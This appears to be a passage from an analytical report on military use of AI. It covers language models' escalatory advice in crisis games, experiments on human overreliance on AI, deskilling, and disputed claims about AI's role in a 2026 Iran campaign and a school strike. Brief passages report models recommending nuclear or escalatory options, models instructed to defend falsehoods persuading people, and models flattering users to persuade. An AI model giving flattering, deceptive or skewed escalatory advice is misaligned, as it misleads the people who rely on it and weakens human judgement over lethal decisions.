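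The changes are easy to make and worth trying, but the game didn't measure whether a country achieved its aims. A model that always concedes would get an excellent score but might be a terrible adviser to a country under attack. And if 50 words can halve the escalation, other words can probably raise it. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, two added sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models. An officer describing a real crisis might well truthfully write the first of those sentences.

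### From a simulated crisis to staff work

These percentages are not forecasts of what Gemini or ChatGPT would do in a headquarters, where planners have orders, lawyers and a commander, and most staff questions have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The tests also used ordinary commercial versions of the models. A military system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave better or worse, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each finished system separately. The newest models named in these studies date from early 2026, and the commercial versions have changed since then.

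Still, some features that make the games artificial are normal in military work. League and Dawson saw escalation once a player had an explicit goal, and GPT-5.2 became aggressive when it had a deadline. An operations order contains both. If they cause the escalation, a staff can't avoid it by asking more realistic questions.

Officers would reject most of the shocking suggestions, such as bombing a refugee camp, if they read them carefully. A milder bias toward escalation is harder to notice. Suppose a model offers three responses to a border incident, all of them forms of pressure: sanctions, a show of force and a limited strike. Each is lawful and well argued, and the staff could debate them for an hour without noticing that none is a compromise. This is a realistic worry because the models Payne tested never chose a concession. It isn't inevitable, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended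 no escalation in 58% of its answers to questions from Jensen and colleagues.

Human advisers have biases too, and a commander gets to know them. These biases also vary, so a hawkish colonel may work beside a more cautious officer. When many headquarters consult the same model, they may all get advice biased in the same direction, and comparing that advice won't reveal the bias.

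## Why do trained people rely on AI too much?

A model's mistake usually does harm only if somebody accepts it. The Pentagon therefore relies on users to catch mistakes, both on GenAI.mil and in Maven. In experiments, however, trained professionals often accept wrong advice from a computer, which weakens this safeguard. People also reject good advice, and some studies of soldiers found more distrust than deference.

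### Overreliance and underuse

Relying on a tool is justified as far as its measured reliability on the task supports it. Overreliance means depending on the tool more than that, and underuse means depending on it less. For single decisions, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use this scheme:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
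| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Accepting a wrong output once doesn't prove overreliance. Someone who follows a tool that is right 99% of the time will occasionally follow it when it is wrong, and may still do better than they would alone.

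The scheme leaves out errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. These are harder to study but probably common in staff work, since an officer who reads a clear summary has little reason to check whether it left anything out, such as an audit.

Trusting an automated system too much or too little can kill people. Failures in a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

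### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

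People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate it, while those who know more see its limits.

The pattern is believable, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they gave up little accuracy by following the advice. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study included few people with much technical knowledge.

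Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed the AI when it was wrong about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These figures are adjusted for skill at the task and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

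The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure shows little about distrust, because it apparently includes rounds in which people had already given the right answer and kept it. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), including those in which they and the AI agreed.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain their better judgement. However, the teaching was not randomly assigned, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

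Serving soldiers can be more suspicious of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information closed this gap and that they found no automation bias.

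This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. But they can trust an AI less than a colleague and still trust it too much. Soldiers who approved 90% of an officer's proposed strikes and 80% of an AI's would show aversion by this measure, but they would be relying on the AI too much if only half of its targets were valid. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching.

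*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers watched video clips and decided whether to shoot a stranger. Some clips had labels that imitated AI image recognition, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels had a detectable effect on the trainees' decisions. The trainees seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves, which a staff officer can't do when a model summarises fifty documents.

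### Advice from a language model

None of those experiments used a language model, which can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed some models always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

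When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the model that was always right. In another experiment, participants trusted model advisers more than human ones, by 83% to 65%.

The first experiment used undergraduates with little at stake, and a model instructed to defend a falsehood is worse than any an office would knowingly use. But much staff work resembles the condition without feedback, since an officer who sends a report to Congress may never learn which of its claims were false.

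Doctors are probably the best available comparison for officers, because both are trained professionals who make serious decisions with incomplete information. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice.

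Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the loss came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Participants could ignore the advice, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed advice was wrong in half the cases, far more often than a good model would be, so the trial shows how doctors respond to a wrong answer rather than how often this happens in a clinic.

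Other medical studies found less deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helped with referrals to specialists. Software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying its assessments, although copying would also be hard to detect if the chatbot wrote much the same as they would have.

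Relying on AI too little is also a problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to a model did not significantly improve 50 doctors' reasoning, though the model scored higher by itself. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about military planning teams, which may make little use of helpful tools if they don't change how they work.

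### What makes people defer

People check AI output less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Deadlines make people check even less, though their separate effect is hard to measure. People in the nine-country survey changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, which made it reasonable to rely more on advice.

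People also become less careful with a system that has been reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

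A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more generally that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but staff may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

Fluent wording is a likely cause of overreliance, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some trainee family doctors in Germany considered persuasive wording a source of bias. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing it, finding that AI models persuaded more people through conversation than by simply stating an answer.

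Models also tend to agree with their users. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion. The effect may be less obvious in a headquarters, where a planner who already prefers the northern route may ask a model for that route's advantages, receive a good list, and take the list as independent support.

Orders and fear of blame can add to the pressure. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because it lets them share responsibility for a bad outcome. An officer who wrongly overrules the software can't share that responsibility. Staff could also easily conclude from Hegseth's order to use AI daily that their superiors would rather see them use the tool than question it, although the order doesn't tell anyone to believe its answers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports,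 however, that officers surveyed at two US war colleges in 2023 trusted AI more for non-lethal uses and when a human kept some control.

The Pentagon has also cut its staff. According to DefenseScoop, Glassman said in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through the Deferred Resignation Program, which encouraged federal civilians to leave. He said the downward pressure was "not going away" and the war with Iran was adding work, and he presented GenAI.mil as a way to cope. But a smaller staff has less time to check AI output, and if the people who left were experienced, the Pentagon has also lost some of its best reviewers.

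### How many errors does a reviewer remove?

Suppose a tool gives wrong answers 10% of the time. A reviewer catches and corrects 30% of its errors, but also wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. If e is the tool's error rate, c the share of errors caught and f the share of correct answers wrongly overruled, then

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f = 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 8.8%

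Out of 1,000 answers, 100 start out wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of these but makes 18 correct answers wrong, so the review reduces the number of wrong answers by only 12, to 88.

A catch rate of 30% is within the range found in the mammogram experiment, where radiologists given a wrong suggestion still reached the right rating in 20% to 46% of cases. The table also includes a better tool, which is wrong 2% of the time.

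| Errors the reviewer catches | Final error rate, tool wrong 10% of the time | Final error rate, tool wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 8.8% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

With the better tool, review makes the results worse in every row, because the reviewer has so many correct answers to spoil. Review lowers the error rate only if

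c > f × (1 − e) / e

This means catching more than 18% of the first tool's errors and more than 98% of the second's. Reviewers of a very accurate tool should therefore check the facts before overruling it, rather than rely on a feeling that something is off. The formula counts every error equally, so review that falls below these thresholds can still be worthwhile if it catches the few mistakes that would get people killed and the answers it wrongly overrules are trivial.

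Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for careful review. If a second person with the same habits checks the first one's output from the tool that errs 10% of the time, the error rate falls only from 8.8% to 8.0%. Adding more such reviewers can never bring it below 6.25%, or f / (c + f). A single reviewer who catches 70% of the errors brings it down to 4.8%. So a document signed by five people may be less reliable than one that a single competent officer had time to check.

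### Losing a skill and never learning it

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on how well they know the work, and regular use of AI might erode that knowledge. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decay, through disuse, of a skill someone already had. Junior officers may instead never acquire the skill.

The best-known evidence of skill decay is a study of colonoscopies. Experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that critics objected that the patients differed between the two periods, the study covered only 19 doctors, and the detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

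The evidence on learning is stronger. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, a randomly assigned group solved fraction problems with GPT-5 available until the researchers removed it without warning. On the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, this group got 57% right, compared with 74% for the group that had worked without it from the start.

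The researchers' exclusion rules had probably removed more weak participants from the comparison group. A second experiment fixed this, and the gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the comparison group 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. A session of about 15 minutes can't make adults forget fractions, so missed practice and less willingness to try are more likely explanations.

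Studies of other skills had similar results. In a trial with 52 novice programmers, described in *Brainrot* (2026), those with AI understood the code less well, especially if they used the AI passively. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that how much reasoning people did themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study that found an immediate benefit from AI and no later loss of skill.

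Junior staff officers learn partly by drafting. In the 101st Airborne Division brigade that planned with AI, a tool wrote the first draft of an operations order in 30 minutes, according to the Modern War Institute article. But the tool worked from a transcript of the staff's discussion, so the officers had already done much of the thinking. If the puzzle results apply to planning, this approach should preserve more skill than asking a model for a plan and editing it.

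Today's senior officers learned to draft without AI, which helps them notice what a draft has left out. If their successors learn mostly by approving AI-written text, the share of errors that reviewers catch could fall over the next ten years, though nobody has measured this in a military staff.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Training probably helps, but no study here proves that it does. The cadets were better than the public at rejecting wrong advice, while doctors with 20 hours of instruction still followed bad advice often enough to lower their scores. The medical trial had no untrained group, so those doctors might have done worse without the course. In the nine-country survey, people with a little AI knowledge deferred to AI more than people with none. This suggests that very short courses could be risky, such as the hour with Google that 50,000 Pentagon staff signed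 up for. But the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

There is better evidence for showing users how uncertain the AI's advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, who again received advice with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two additions helped. GenAI.mil already has models from three companies, so the Pentagon could try something similar, although a green light would be misleading whenever the models make the same mistake.

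Explanations are less dependable. They reduced the Israeli soldiers' distrust, but they can just as easily increase trust in a wrong answer. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce overreliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact table a number came from meets that condition, but three paragraphs of reasoning may not.

Planted errors are a good way to measure overreliance, as the medical trials show. They might also reduce it if staff learn promptly what they missed, since feedback made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. At an error rate of 3%, someone who does five tasks has only a 14% chance of meeting an error to learn from. An office could plant more errors in internal drafts, but it would have to remove them reliably afterwards. Nobody has yet tested the method on military staffs.

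*AI as Teammate* argues for practice without AI as a remedy for lost skills but does not test it. A milder option is to limit how much of the answer the assistant gives. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study of high-school mathematics in which ordinary AI help lowered students' later scores without AI, but an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that such restrictions have prevented skill loss but have not yet made people better than those who never used AI.

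Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer also reduces overreliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. The cadets did this in every round, which may be one reason they resisted bad advice so well. But answering first isn't sufficient. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues also did so, and a model still persuaded them to abandon correct answers. A staff officer could write down the likely conclusion and the two or three facts it depends on before opening the portal.

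Software can prompt this kind of thinking too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. In separate interviews, users said a "what if" prompt was more helpful, so the Pentagon shouldn't choose its safeguards by asking staff which they prefer.

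## Did AI bring decisive results in the Iran war?

Operation Epic Fury, the American part of a joint campaign with Israel, began on 28 February 2026. US staffs used Maven and commercial language models from the start, probably on a larger scale than in any earlier war. AI very likely helped them strike more targets sooner. But the strikes had not settled the war by late November, and nobody has published a measurement of how much AI added to them.

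### What Maven did and what the language models did

Maven is older than the language models inside it and does much more than they do. Its image-recognition software picks out possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence, as a former US Navy intelligence officer explains in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Staff can then plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. Maven can also suggest targets, help rank them and recommend fuel and munitions, as Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

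Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. Albergotti wrote that language models scan and summarise documents. The Georgia Tech article describes a larger role for Claude, which helped planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, called Claude an "additional reasoning layer" in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, published in November.

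A planner could miss a fact because of a bad summary, but a bad ranking could move the wrong building to the top of a list. None of these accounts gives an error rate for either task.

Just before the war began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The military reportedly used Claude in the attack anyway (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). In March, the government had to acknowledge that it was still using Claude for the war (L'Orient Today, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*).

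The claim about Grok comes from a pollution case. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of the company's data centers. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a supporting sworn statement that Grok was in use within Maven, and that Maven had "enabled" US forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

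The lawyers went further than Stanley and credited Grok itself with enabling those strikes, according to a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Stanley praised the efficiency that Grok made possible, but he credited the strikes to Maven's "workflows" and did not say when Grok was added to them, Spill reported. US forces had hit just over 2,000 targets by 5 March, so he may have meant the first four days, when Maven was probably still using Claude rather than Grok. He could also have meant a later period, because US forces hit about 3,500 more targets in the following six days. Grok may therefore have helped with all, some or none of the 2,000 strikes.

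| Software | Officially confirmed | Reported by the press or analysts | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | In use; Stanley credits it with 2,000 strikes in 96 hours | Combined intelligence, suggested and ranked targets | How many targets it found that people had not |
| Claude | Still in use for the war in March | Summarised documents, sorted information, helped set priorities | Which strikes it affected, and how often it was wrong |
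| Grok | In use within Maven by June | – | When it arrived and what it did |

### How many targets, and compared with what?

Officials most often measured the campaign by the number of targets struck.

| Date | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | Bloomberg |
| 5 March | Over 2,000 | About 250 | Bloomberg |
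| 11 March | Over 5,500 | About 580 | DefenseScoop |
| After 30 days | Over 11,000 | About 290 | U.S. Army |
| After 38 days | Over 13,000 | About 250 | The Washington Institute |

The first two counts are from Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and the third is from DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the fourth in U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*. Some press accounts date the 13,000 figure to the one-month mark, which is too early. The daily averages are rough because the officials rounded their totals.

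The first-day figure of 1,000 was about three times the daily average over the 38 days. A force that chooses when to start a war can spend weeks beforehand positioning aircraft and assigning missiles to targets. AI may have helped with that preparation, but the first day is a poor guide to the pace it could sustain.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command and ran the campaign, called it nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. Even if that is right, AI can't account for the whole difference, because the two campaigns had different aircraft, weapons, enemies and aims, and 23 years of other improvements came between them.

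Another comparison with the 2003 Iraq war comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It reported that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had needed 2,000 in that war. CSET had written about this team by August 2024, before the Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies, so the gain probably came mainly from data fusion, image recognition and better organisation rather than from a language model.

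If both comparisons are roughly right, targeting staffs became about 100 times more productive while the scale of the attack only doubled. Both can be true because bombers, crews, tankers and missiles also limit how much a force can strike, and faster target selection doesn't supply more of them. Maven's main benefit may be freeing nearly 2,000 people for other work, which would be very valuable but wouldn't show up in counts of targets.

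The counts also don't show what the strikes did, since a missile may miss, hit a decoy or damage a building the enemy had already left. Officials have not explained whether two aim points on one base count as one target or two.

### Hours into seconds

On 11 March Cooper said that advanced AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He did not name a process or a tool, and his only baseline was "used to". He added that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, so the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it can't have shrunk to seconds.

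Suppose it used to take six hours to gather and compare the intelligence on a missile launcher, half an hour for an officer and a lawyer to review the result, and two hours for an aircraft to get there. If software cuts the first step to ten seconds, the total falls from eight and a half hours to two and a half. The whole process is then 3.4 times faster, which could be enough to catch the launcher before it moves, but a headline figure based on the first step alone would be a speedup of more than 2,000 times.

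Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, gave a much more useful account. According to Air Force Times (2026), he told senators in May that his staff had built a tool on the first day of the war to warn aircraft of Iranian threats. The information starts as Top Secret intelligence and must be converted to the lower Secret level before it can go to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. This took people 20 to 30 minutes, while AI "bots" did it in two to three seconds.

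The task here is clear and the baseline is at least stated, although it is Conley's figure rather than a published test. The gain also makes military sense, because a Reaper drone cruises at roughly 370 km/h. It covers 120 to 185 km in the 20 to 30 minutes that human staff take to handle a warning, compared with about 300 metres in three seconds.

Part of that gain comes from removing an approval step, which saves time whatever the software does. Conley said that the team had put people "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the process but no longer handle each message. This may well be sensible for warnings, because a false alarm usually causes only a detour, but a mistake could expose a secret source or leave out part of a threat. Conley gave no error rate, and it is unclear whether the bots used a language model or simpler software that fills in a fixed format.

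Conley's second claim, that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", is harder to judge. He said that the Air Force had data indicating this but did not present it. Iran would not necessarily have shot down every aircraft that turned away after a warning. If the tool warned 200 aircraft, for example, it saved ten if one in 20 would otherwise have been shot down, but only one if the rate was one in 200.

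By mid-May Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack plane, and Iran had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reaper drones. These losses don't show whether the tool saved dozens of aircraft or hardly any. The Air Force could learn more by comparing losses per flight hour between crews that received the faster warnings and crews on similar missions that did not.

Even so, this is the best evidence from the war that AI helped. If crews received correct warnings 20 minutes sooner, that probably made some of them safer.

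### How long did people have to check a target?

A thousand targets in 24 hours works out at one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that an officer had 86 seconds to decide whether each one was lawful, but this doesn't follow. Many people can review targets at the same time, and they can do it long before the strike:

average review time = (number of reviewers × hours each reviewer works) ÷ number of targets

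If 50 people each spent ten hours working on 1,000 targets, each target would get an average of half an hour of one person's time. This calculation doesn't use the rate of strikes.

Much of this work came before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a list of targets built up over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Staff would also have rechecked each planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. These sources described the usual practice, so their accounts can't show how thoroughly staff followed it in February.

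There are signs of strain. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, reports that some of the intelligence was several years old and that staff added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, they had less time to check each target.

When a target appears during the fighting, a late decision can be useless, because a mobile launcher, for example, may stay in place for only a few minutes. Albergotti reports that the military's AI mostly helps with such unknown or moving targets. Pressure to approve the software's suggestion is probably greatest for these targets too. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the time for review "exceedingly small", as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed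 by AI* (2026) for Newsweek. He may be right about these targets, but the Pentagon has published no review times for them or for targets chosen before the fighting.

An average time per target could mislead, because some targets need more checking than others. Ten minutes is far too little for a building with a new wall around it, though it is plenty for an air base that satellites photographed yesterday. In a good process, reviewers would spend their time on the doubtful cases, which AI could help to find.

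### Did the strikes decide anything?

AI was decisive only if the campaign settled the war on the terms the United States wanted and would not have done so without AI. The evidence does not show that the campaign settled the war on those terms.

Cooper said that US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. Some support for this comes from Caine, who told reporters on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90% since the start of the operation. Such large declines in attacks are better evidence than the number of targets struck, but launches can also fall because a country is saving its remaining missiles. Degrading Iran's ability is also a modest goal, since destroying even a tenth of its missiles would count.

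O'Connor wrote on November 26 that Iran was still striking at US forces in the region and at the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. The first day's strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, arguably the most important target, but his son now leads the country.

The target list also shows the gap between strikes and results. Trump said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces then struck about 7,500 more targets in less than four weeks. By July, according to Axios' sources, Cooper was telling the Pentagon and the White House that the list was mostly exhausted. Iran kept fighting with whatever was not on the list or what it had repaired or rebuilt.

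Faster software can't do much about this. If a headquarters has 500 worthwhile targets, a system that processes 1,000 a day runs out in half a day. It can search for more, but these will usually be less valuable or harder to tell apart from civilian buildings. It also can't work out from images and intercepted messages alone how much damage would make a government accept terms.

Feldstein makes a similar argument. He told O'Connor that the targeting systems maximise the number of potential military targets and that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is a fair description of official statements, since Cooper presented fast processing and large totals as progress towards victory, but there is not enough evidence that it explains the outcome. Feldstein does not show that leaders would have chosen a better strategy with slower tools, and American governments overestimated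 what bombing could achieve long before they had AI.

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the strategist John Arquilla (2026) judged that strategic air power had failed "yet again" in Iran, even with AI's help. If he is right, AI sped up a weak strategy but did not cause its failure, and it would not have deserved the credit for a success either.

Others blame the decision to stop. Jack Keane, a retired American general, believes Iran could have been defeated, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Why did Donald Trump stop when Iran could have been defeated?* (2026). If he is right, the lack of a victory doesn't prove that the strikes were ineffective. But his view is hard to reconcile with a nearly exhausted target list, unless he meant a wider campaign against targets not on the list. His view also doesn't support the claim that AI was decisive, because he attributes the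 result to a political decision.

Officials make four kinds of claim about these tools. The war provides good evidence that staffs used them and reasonable evidence that the tools saved time on some tasks. Most of the evidence on the quality of the work is secret, and the claim that the force wins more is unproven. AI could still have reduced American losses and Iranian launches, but testing that would require an estimate of both without the tools, which nobody has published.

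### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who gave at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

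The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was once inside the compound, until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures. By 2026 the school had its own website, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

US officials have told reporters much that the government has not confirmed. Reuters first reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the school strike in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A formal investigation followed (Michigan Public, 2026). Asked about the strike on television that month, Hegseth said "we're still investigating" and that the United States never targets civilians. His office referred the question of AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer,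 2026).

KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation was in its final stages by 19 June. The Associated Press (2026) found that two weeks later the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. On 13 July a group of Democratic senators demanded the results within a week. CNN then reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the attack.

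Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation, because it appears in the preliminary findings that officials described to The New York Times and fits the history of the wall. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on old data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires before an attack.

Whether AI was to blame is much less certain. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. Investigators also examined whether AI models or other data software were at fault, but neither the lawmakers' question nor the investigation is evidence that the software was. Albergotti's sources instead blamed analysts, who they said had failed to notice changes in the satellite images and had missed public information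 about the school or had not entered it in the database.

AI could have contributed in several ways, and the evidence for each is different:

| Possible cause | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Image recognition chose the site as a new target | Unlikely, since the compound had probably been on a human-made list for years |
| A language model summarised or ranked the target without noticing that the data was old | Possible, but no published evidence |
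| Staff trusted the software's output and skipped a check | Press reports mention overreliance on AI; no official finding |
| Software warned staff and they ignored it | Three anonymous sources told CNN about such alerts |
| The pace of the campaign left too little time to check | Plausible; no published review times |

CNN's sources said that staff ignored repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, to verify the old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". If that is accurate, staff overrode a correct warning from the software, which would be the opposite of automation bias, at least at that step. They may still have trusted the platform too much in another way, for example by assuming that any target still on its list must be sound.

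Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make the mistake people made, because it can process far more information. An AI tool that compared new satellite pictures with old ones, or searched the internet for each address, might well have found the school. Former officials said reviewers could have asked for an automated comparison of images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

But a model has to receive the new pictures or search for the address. One that works only from the targeting database will write a clear summary saying that the building belongs to a naval base. The invented convoy plan with the outdated bridge survey failed for the same reason. Neither "AI did it" nor "AI would have prevented it" is justified until investigators publish when someone last verified the target, which software handled it, and who saw the warnings.

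### Checking before and after a strike

Larry Lewis, who founded an AI center at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies the existing process will only make the same mistake faster.

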